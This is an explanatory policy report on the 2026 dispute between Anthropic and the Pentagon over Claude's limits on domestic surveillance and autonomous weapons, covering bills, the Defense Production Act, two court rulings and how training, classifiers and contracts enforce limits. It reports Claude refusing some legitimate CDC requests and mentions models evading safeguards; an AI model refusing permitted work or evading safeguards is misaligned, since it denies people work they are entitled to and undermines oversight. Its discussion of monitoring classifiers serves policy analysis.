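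Until recently, the cost of labour limited what agencies could do with such data. If an analyst needs an hour to reconstruct one person's week from location records, doing the same for a million people would take a million hours, or 500 years of full-time work. A model that does the job cheaply removes that limit without any change in the law. Legislators who tolerated agencies buying the data might not have done so if they had expected machines to read all of it.

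The government can reply that closing the gaps is a job for Congress, and that Congress may have left them open on purpose. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it. A supplier that bans the practice gives the bill's supporters some of what they failed to win in Congress. This argument has some force, but a bill stalling in the Senate is poor evidence that Congress has considered the effects of AI and approved of them.

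The administration can also point to its own memorandum, NSPM-11, which forbids defence and intelligence agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. But Anthropic and the civil liberties groups are worried about lawful surveillance, which a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't cover.

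The authority argument is also weaker for domestic surveillance than for weapons. Its first premise is about who decides how the country fights, and watching Americans at home is mostly not fighting. Another premise is that voters and courts can hold officials to account, which is hard when people do not know the government is watching them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

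If a supplier sets a limit because the law is outdated, the limit should be temporary. If Congress held hearings on AI surveillance and then deliberately allowed a certain practice, the supplier could no longer say that the law had not caught up. It would have to lift the limit or argue that the practice was wrong despite being lawful.

### When the use is wrong even if lawful

Anthropic made that moral argument as well. In his January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in a public statement on 26 February he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose.

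A company has no conscience, so a claim of conscience has to rest on the people who run it and do its work. A soldier must obey lawful orders she thinks unwise, because the military could not function otherwise, but an engineer at a software company has not enlisted. Even in a draft, US law excuses people whose religious or moral beliefs forbid them to fight in any war, though not people who object only to a particular war. Anthropic's objection to two uses of Claude is similarly selective. This would hurt its case if it had a legal duty to serve, but at the time of the dispute nobody had ordered it to supply anything.

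Catholic moral theology offers a useful way to judge how far someone shares the blame for another person's wrongdoing. Cooperation is "formal", and never permissible, when the helper wants the wrong to happen. It is "material" when the helper does not, and whether it is wrong then depends on how direct the help is, how serious the wrong is and how good the reason for helping is. A developer whose model condenses reports that an agency later misuses is only remotely involved. One that knowingly adapts its model to compile files on millions of law-abiding citizens is much more directly involved, and its staff would have a far better case for refusing.

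The government's main reply is that nobody elected AI developers to make these judgments. This objection would be decisive if Anthropic had claimed a right to stop the country from doing something, but a company can refuse to take part without claiming that right. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer announced that it would keep its products out of American execution chambers, although executions were lawful in the states concerned. This made executions harder to carry out, but states remained free to look for other suppliers or methods, and several did. The Pentagon had the same freedom in 2026, and the district court called it "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, even while ruling against the measures it had taken to punish Anthropic.

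A more practical reply is that limits set by many suppliers would be hard to follow together. Eight companies signed agreements in May 2026 to put their technology on classified networks. If each insisted on two moral limits, an officer using a system that combined all their products might have to keep track of 16. The officer could easily break one by accident or give up a legitimate task out of caution. This is a good reason for suppliers to keep moral limits few and clear, and for governments to prefer a common set of rules.

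People who defend Anthropic's right to refuse must also accept refusals they dislike. The owner of another AI company, for example, might forbid the use of his model to defend Taiwan because he believes the United States should not defend it. Anyone who finds that alarming has a reason to want several suppliers, or a law that settles what all of them must provide.

A supplier's refusal on moral grounds is easiest to defend when the supplier announces it early, accepts the loss of business and does not obstruct the buyer's search for a replacement. Anthropic largely met those conditions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

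### Leaving it to Congress

Many people who trust neither Hegseth nor Amodei to set the limits would have Congress set them. Members of Congress are elected, unlike company executives, and they are independent of the department that wants to use the technology. A statute would also bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and a new defence secretary could not rewrite it alone.

The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some military decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Her bill would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, to track or profile people in the United States, or to use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The last two prohibitions resemble Anthropic's limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) similarly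 urged Congress to give members of the armed forces the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons, and cited Vice President Vance's calls for humans to keep making life-and-death decisions.

Other senators, most of them Democrats, introduced their own bills in May and June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them and finds broad agreement on human control, training, testing, monitoring and a few outright prohibitions. None of the bills fully defines "meaningful human control" or specifies how much time a person needs to review an AI system's recommendation. The prohibitions also do not cover most software that helps people choose targets, which is how the armed forces reportedly used Claude.

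### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

If any of these ideas becomes law, it will most likely be through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version for fiscal 2027 on 16 June 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July.

The Senate committee's version would limit AI more strictly. The Arms Control Association traces most of the relevant text to a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene in or stop its use of force. The Pentagon would have to record how its systems selected targets and keep a collection of reports on failures and near misses. The text would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Just Security reports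 that it would also prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, ban certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and drop the waiver in Slotkin's bill.

Even this version would not have reproduced Anthropic's limits. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A weapon could still select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, as long as someone could supervise and stop it. The protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. Basumallik and colleagues add that the text did not mention the waiver in Directive 3000.09, so it was unclear whether the Pentagon could keep using it.

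The text covered more than weapons. Clark, an analyst who directs a defence centre at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon would need "some kind of governance" for the AI systems that planned strikes on Iran.

The House version would leave more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. It would also set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems.

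On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) then still had to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. Negotiators can rewrite or drop anything in the earlier versions, so they are evidence of what each side wanted but not of what the law will require.

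A separate bill from October 2026 has sponsors from both parties, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose their security practices and any past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or took worrying actions unprompted. They would also have 72 hours to report the theft of a model and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. These duties would not decide what the Pentagon may do with a model, but they would help with disputes about reliability, because officials would get information about failures that suppliers now share voluntarily.

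The main practical weakness of leaving the limits to Congress is that it is slow. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing its AI models, but the framework is not due until June 2027 and the first assessments are not due until January 2028. By contrast, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to their contracts. Developers release new models several times a year, so several generations could enter military service before the first assessments are complete.

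Until Congress acts, either the Pentagon's policy or the supplier's contract will set the limits on surveillance and weapons. If a surveillance ban proves too strict, officials lose some information, but Congress can authorise the practice later. If leaving it out proves to be the mistake, the government may already hold files on millions of people, which are difficult to take back. That favours keeping a surveillance limit in the meantime. With weapons, a mistake in either direction can kill people, so the better choice depends more on how reliable the model is and whether the armed forces have another way to do the job.

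## What the law can compel and what it can punish

US law does not generally require AI developers, or other companies, to supply the armed forces. But the president can order a particular company to do so under the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon can make refusal expensive by shutting a supplier out of defence work. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both measures on 24 February 2026, but carried out only the exclusion from defence work.

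### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress wrote the Act during the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined how it might apply to an AI developer a few days after Hegseth's threat became public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, gives both sides' arguments, though he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The power to compel is in Title I of the Act, which allows the president to do three things:

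- **Set priorities.** A company must perform defence contracts and orders before any others.
- **Compel acceptance.** A company that the president finds capable of doing the work must accept a contract and perform it.
- **Allocate.** The president can distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires.

Government agencies regularly use the first power, including for software. Officials attach a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must fill that order ahead of others. Suppose a developer's computers can handle 100 million requests a day, but its customers want to send 110 million. If the Pentagon sends 20 million of those under a rated order, the developer must answer all 20 million, which leaves capacity for only 80 million of the other customers' 90 million requests.

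The government has used the other two powers much less. It rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War and redirected vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since Korea. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on how far it goes.

President Biden used a different part of the Act, Title VII, to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded. That precedent makes it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but it only required developers to report, which is a much lighter duty than having to supply the government.

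### Three demands the government could make

The government could use a Title I order to demand the Claude that Anthropic already sells, the same model without the usage policy, or a retrained model. The law is clearest on the first demand and least clear on the last, because the Act doesn't specify whether the government can demand something a company doesn't make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. Baker replies that Congress should have said so plainly if it meant to give the president that power. Federal regulations give his view some support, since they let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

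| Demand | The government's best argument | The developer's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| The existing product, ahead of other customers | This is the ordinary use of a priority order | Little to say |
| The same model without its usage policy | The model is unchanged, and the president may set the conditions of supply | The policy is part of the product, and nobody can buy the model without it |
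| A retrained model | The Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology | This is a new product, and making it could amount to forced speech |

The first demand would have been useless to Hegseth, whose objection was to Anthropic's terms.

He most likely meant the second demand. If the government used the priority power, it would face a regulation that lets a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", although the Commerce Department can again override this. The text of the allocation power contains no such obstacle. Rozenshtein thinks its breadth arguably favours the government, and he quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Anthropic had weakened its position somewhat by giving the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers, which suggests that the terms can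 change without changing the product. But it had never offered the Pentagon a version without the two bans.

An order of this kind would release the Pentagon from a promise, but it would not change how Claude responds to requests. If the model's training led it to refuse a task, officials would have to make the third demand.

Retraining looks much more like making a new product. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, ruling that the government was asking the court for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute about court orders. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which does grant a power to compel. But the Supreme Court has become suspicious of agencies that find sweeping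 powers in vague statutes, and it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that reasoning. A developer could also argue that choosing how a model responds is expression protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions made by algorithms count as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends.

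A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court within days to suspend it, since disobedience can be a crime. Hegseth may not have needed an order because, as Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour, and uncertainty about the law makes the threat more frightening.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress has always given the Act an end date. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 extensions since 1950. Congress has also let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025.

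The Defense Production Act's latest term was due to end on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that never expire, and the power to compel is not among them. A House bill would have extended the Act for five years, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

Congress seems to have extended the Defense Production Act, but perhaps only by ten weeks. A stopgap spending law that took effect on 2 September funds the government until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved the end dates of several unrelated programmes from 30 September to 11 December, and the Act's end date may have been moved too. The administration was still using the Act in late October. Roll Call's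 *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money for a gas pipeline, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) described a plan to increase fuel refining. Both cases involved spending, so they don't settle whether the president could still compel a company to accept an order.

When the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, though work under existing ones continues, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* during the 2025 lapse. A threat like Hegseth's would then have no legal force until Congress renewed the Act.

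### Why the president cannot simply take a model

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court limited what a president can do without Congress's permission. In April of that year, with the Korean War under way and steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The government had a serious national security argument, because the mills made the steel for weapons and ammunition. The Court still ruled against Truman, six to three, holding that the president's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither supplied it.

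In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson argued in a separate opinion, which lawyers now cite more often than the main one, that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorisation and weakest when he acts against its wishes, as Truman had.

The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures of property at the time, but Truman's lawyers had found the procedure too slow and cumbersome. Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president who wanted to take over a developer's data centres or confiscate its models would therefore need another statute that allowed it, and declaring an emergency would not be enough by itself. An order to accept a contract under Title I is different, because Congress did authorise such orders. A court would have to decide what Title I covers before it could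 decide whether the president had exceeded it.

*Youngstown* gives companies little protection when the president stops buying from them. Anthropic relied on the case to challenge Trump's order that federal agencies stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California otherwise ruled in Anthropic's favour, but it held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the constitutional authority to give the order.

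### From the meeting to the designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about it being unsafe or open to tampering, according to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute. He then gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to have in military systems and the second that the military could not do without it.

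Amodei refused on 26 February. Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the six-month phase-out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added a much broader ban, under which no company that did business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours, and the Treasury and others followed the next week.

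Michael finished the four-page memorandum that became the Pentagon's entire case on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

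On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the armed forces to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued four days later. It had to file in two courts because Hegseth had used two different statutes.

### Two statutes with one label

Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases to reduce a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that foreign-made components could expose military systems to attack. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 supply chain security law that covers the whole federal government.

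| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Purchases covered | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
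| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Under either statute, the agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

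Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the "supply-chain risk" label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Applying it to an American company over a contract term therefore tested how broadly both definitions could apply.

Neither statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and government lawyers soon gave up defending it. They told the San Francisco court that the first designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers. They also said a contractor with a general licence for Claude could use it to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, lists these assurances. But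 Hegseth never withdrew his post announcing the ban, and more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of working with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### The San Francisco ruling

The district court suspended all the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Three of its findings would matter to any supplier that refuses a contract term.

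The first concerned free speech. The government may not punish people for criticising it, and the court decided that it had done this to Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's politics in their posts. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while the two bans were in force, and no official had recorded any concern that the company was a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

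Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. The court didn't believe them, partly because they had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, agreeing to Hegseth's terms would not have removed it.

The court also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. Michael's main worry was that the company could switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic could quickly have corrected this misunderstanding, because it had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them. The government dropped that claim in court and argued instead that a future update might contain hidden flaws. But the Pentagon decides when to install an update, so the court saw no emergency that justified acting without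 warning.

Finally, the court held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The statute covers covert attacks by an adversary, and Anthropic had argued openly for contract terms. The court thought that if being difficult to "trust" were enough, the defence secretary could use the label on any supplier that annoyed him. It also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, and that the wrong official had assessed the risk. Pentagon regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had done it himself while negotiating with the company.

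The judgment left the Pentagon free to drop Claude through its normal purchasing procedures.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It thought the risk of financial harm to one company was less serious than the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September she joined Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion upholding the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

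Under Katsas's reading of section 4713, a supply chain risk exists if "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, was manipulation in the statute's sense. It accepted that the company meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this and other passages from the opinion.

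The majority also answered the argument that had persuaded the San Francisco court, that Anthropic could not interfere with a model the Pentagon had already installed. It replied that Anthropic shaped each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber". A supplier of a fast-changing product has influence over its customer even if it cannot turn the product off. This is a reasonable point, but it applies to every frontier developer, and government lawyers had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

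In the majority's view, the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation set Anthropic apart. Press reports identified the operation as the raid that captured Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding. The San Francisco court had given the episode little weight because the company took no action and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

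The majority held that the requirement to consider milder measures allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining every way each contractor might use Claude. It held that the late notice did no harm because Anthropic got the supporting documents on 19 March and sent a response, which Hegseth rejected on 3 June. It rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

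### Where the two courts disagree

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's reading of the older statute. The difference in wording between the two statutes explains much of the courts' split over whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Their statements about the Constitution are harder to reconcile, because the same Constitution applies under both statutes.

This is partly because the courts were reviewing different acts. The San Francisco court had to judge the two social media posts and the boycott as well as a designation, and the posts were full of insults about the company's ideology. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks much more like a purchasing decision.

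The courts also disagreed about motive. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, and tied it to a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Anthropic's position was already in the news when he made the threat, and the government had no need to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic if it only wanted a different contract, so the boycott is much easier to explain as a punishment.

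### Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Henderson thought that Anthropic did not present a supply chain risk under section 4713 either. According to Bot Mutiny, she argued in her dissent that "manipulate" means an intentionally subversive and deceptive act, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously". In her view, the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

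The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute has "an adversary", which suggests it meant to cover more than enemies. But it also kept most of the older list of hostile acts, and it would be odd to end such a list with a word that covers ordinary product design. A company that sells the Pentagon a drone with a built-in height limit has designed it to deny a function, yet few people would call the limit a threat to the supply chain. The majority could answer that the statute's other conditions prevent such absurd results, because the secretary must also find the exclusion necessary. That requirement gives companies some protection, but less if courts accept his finding as readily as this one did.

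Henderson also said that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the three judges to reconsider the case or the full court to rehear it. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that this one probably will, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major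 cases since 2018. The exclusion stands until the court acts. The San Francisco ruling can also be appealed, so neither decision is likely to be final.

### What a refusal costs under the present law

Neither court said that Anthropic had been obliged to sell Claude to the Pentagon, with or without its two limits. The San Francisco court had no reason to consider the question, because the government was no longer trying to compel anything. The D.C. Circuit treated "any lawful use" as a term the Pentagon was entitled to insist on, but did not say that Anthropic had to accept it. An exclusion order is also poorly suited to enforcing a duty to supply, because it forbids the supply.

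The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier to sell a model with conditions on its use. A developer that has never worked with the armed forces has no defence contracts to lose, while one that offers its model for everything except mass surveillance could lose its contracts, be cut off from subcontracting and acquire a label normally meant for companies linked to hostile states. A cautious developer with moral objections to one use might conclude that it is safer to stay out of defence work altogether, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer models to choose from.

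If the president issued an order under the Defense Production Act, the developer would then have a legal duty to comply, at least until a court ruled otherwise. On Klosko's account of fair shares, it might also have a moral reason to comply. No court has yet decided whether such an order could override a usage policy or require a developer to retrain its model. Congress has to renew the Act every few years and could use the next renewal to answer both questions.

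## What a supplier's limits achieve in practice

Anthropic lost its defence business because it would not give up two contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. A developer can also train limits into the model, or run software alongside it that monitors requests and blocks some of them. These three kinds of limit fail in different ways on a classified network, where the developer may be unable to see anything its customer does.

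### Training a model to refuse

A model trained to refuse certain requests will usually refuse them wherever it runs, even on a network with no connection to its developer and with nobody monitoring it. But its response can depend only on the request and the data it is given. Suppose an analyst uploads a million phone-location records and asks which phones were in a certain building on a certain night. The phones might belong to a foreign militia or to people attending a church in Ohio. If the analyst has replaced the names and places with codes, the two requests look the same, so the model can't help track the militia without also being willing to help watch the congregation. Similarly, when a model labels vehicles in photographs, nothing in its input shows whether a person will read the label or a missile will act on it.

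Training can also make a model refuse too much. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode in the lawsuit over Anthropic's blacklisting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave it little weight, because nothing suggested that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or negligent or disliked how Anthropic fixed the problem. The CDC was also not using Claude Gov, the national security version.

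A developer can reduce unwanted refusals by adapting its model to the customer, but the customer may ask for hardly any refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defined OpenAI's "Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed this wording in a draft and that the company had rejected it, so even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for such a model. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but took this back within hours and later said it was not the final one. The government blacked out the matching passage in the version of 27 February 2026, so outsiders can't check what replaced it.

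According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Google and xAI removed some of their models' built-in restrictions for GenAI.mil, while OpenAI offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its usual refusals.

Before delivering a model, developers also have to decide what it should refuse. Anthropic can't access the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so it could respond to a new kind of misuse only by training a new model and waiting for the Pentagon to install it.

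### Software that watches or blocks

Monitoring software, often called a classifier, scores requests and answers for risk. Depending on how the developer sets it up, it may block a request or alert a person. It can detect patterns that the model would miss when deciding whether to refuse a single request, such as 500 harmless-looking searches that together make a file on one journalist. The developer can update it without retraining the model.

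Claude Gov's software produced risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. They could protect people only if someone on the government's side read them and was willing to object.

The commentator thezvi gives a different account in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. He writes that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests outright and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor what users asked. He relied partly on private sources, whereas the court relied on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector work that the government did not rebut, so the court's account is probably better. As a safety-minded company, Anthropic also had an interest in not admitting that it could see so little, although in this lawsuit the admission helped it show that it could not sabotage the model.

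OpenAI says it has much more control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that its models for classified work run only in the cloud, that the company operates and updates the classifiers itself, and that its engineers with security clearances take part. This would let the company "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see and stop things that Anthropic could not.

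One reason for doubt is that the government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section before giving the document to Biddle. It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request, because the same contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. thezvi reports that both sides in Anthropic's talks cared so much about the wording because they believed such a clause would make it illegal to design safeguards that refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. He adds that this belief may be wrong. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just won the work his own company had lost.

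If an engineer with a clearance saw the Pentagon compiling files on American protesters, she could tell colleagues with the right clearance, an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but she could not lawfully tell the newspapers anything classified.

### Promises in the contract

A contract can forbid using a model for a particular purpose, even if neither training nor software can reliably recognise that purpose. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans covers the use of the coded phone records from Ohio even if Claude and every classifier fail to recognise it as surveillance. But the supplier has to rely on the customer to keep its word. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the US had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know. A company that can't find out whether its model helped to select a target in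 a widely reported strike is unlikely to discover a secret surveillance programme by itself.

Such a ban can still have an effect. Government departments have lawyers who read contracts, and most officials would rather not break one. An official who is uneasy about an order can point to the clause. The Pentagon also went to considerable trouble to get rid of Anthropic's two bans, which suggests that it expected to obey them. (It may have objected to them purely on principle.)

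Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms are the easiest to compare, though neither contract is public in full.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms, February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Customers accept a list of restrictions | The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
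| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Automated decisions | No separate ban at issue in the dispute | No high-stakes decisions for which the rules require human approval |
| Supplier's view of use | No access to requests or risk scores | The company says it runs its own classifiers |

### OpenAI's clause on weapons

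The second of three "red lines" in OpenAI's announcement is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause is narrower, because it forbids the system to direct such weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy might allow an officer to release drones over a desert to hunt for tanks, in which case the clause would allow it too.

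The Pentagon can also rewrite its policy, and Trump has told it to. OpenAI says later changes cannot loosen its limits because its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. The wording only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites the 2023 directive by date, but the ban on independent direction refers to law and policy in general, with no date. thezvi thinks the contract arguably fixes the directive in its present form, but that the directive would be little barrier in practice anyway.

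OpenAI's better protection may be technical. It says that its agreement allows models only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That rules out a drone that has to work while the enemy jams its radio link. It does not obviously rule out a model in a data centre that picks targets and sends them to a hundred drones over a working connection. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made no difference because a model of this kind would always run in the cloud.

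### OpenAI's clause on surveillance

The main protection in the contract that OpenAI first published, on 28 February, was a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, read in line with existing law. Fortune (2026) reported legal experts' concerns about a possible gap in the law on analysing Americans' data in bulk. An analysis in Tech Policy Press concluded that OpenAI was treating compliance with the law as a sufficient safeguard, but compliance does little to address concerns about what the law permits.

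On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording for its Pentagon contract. Under it, the Pentagon must not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under the contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said those agencies would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

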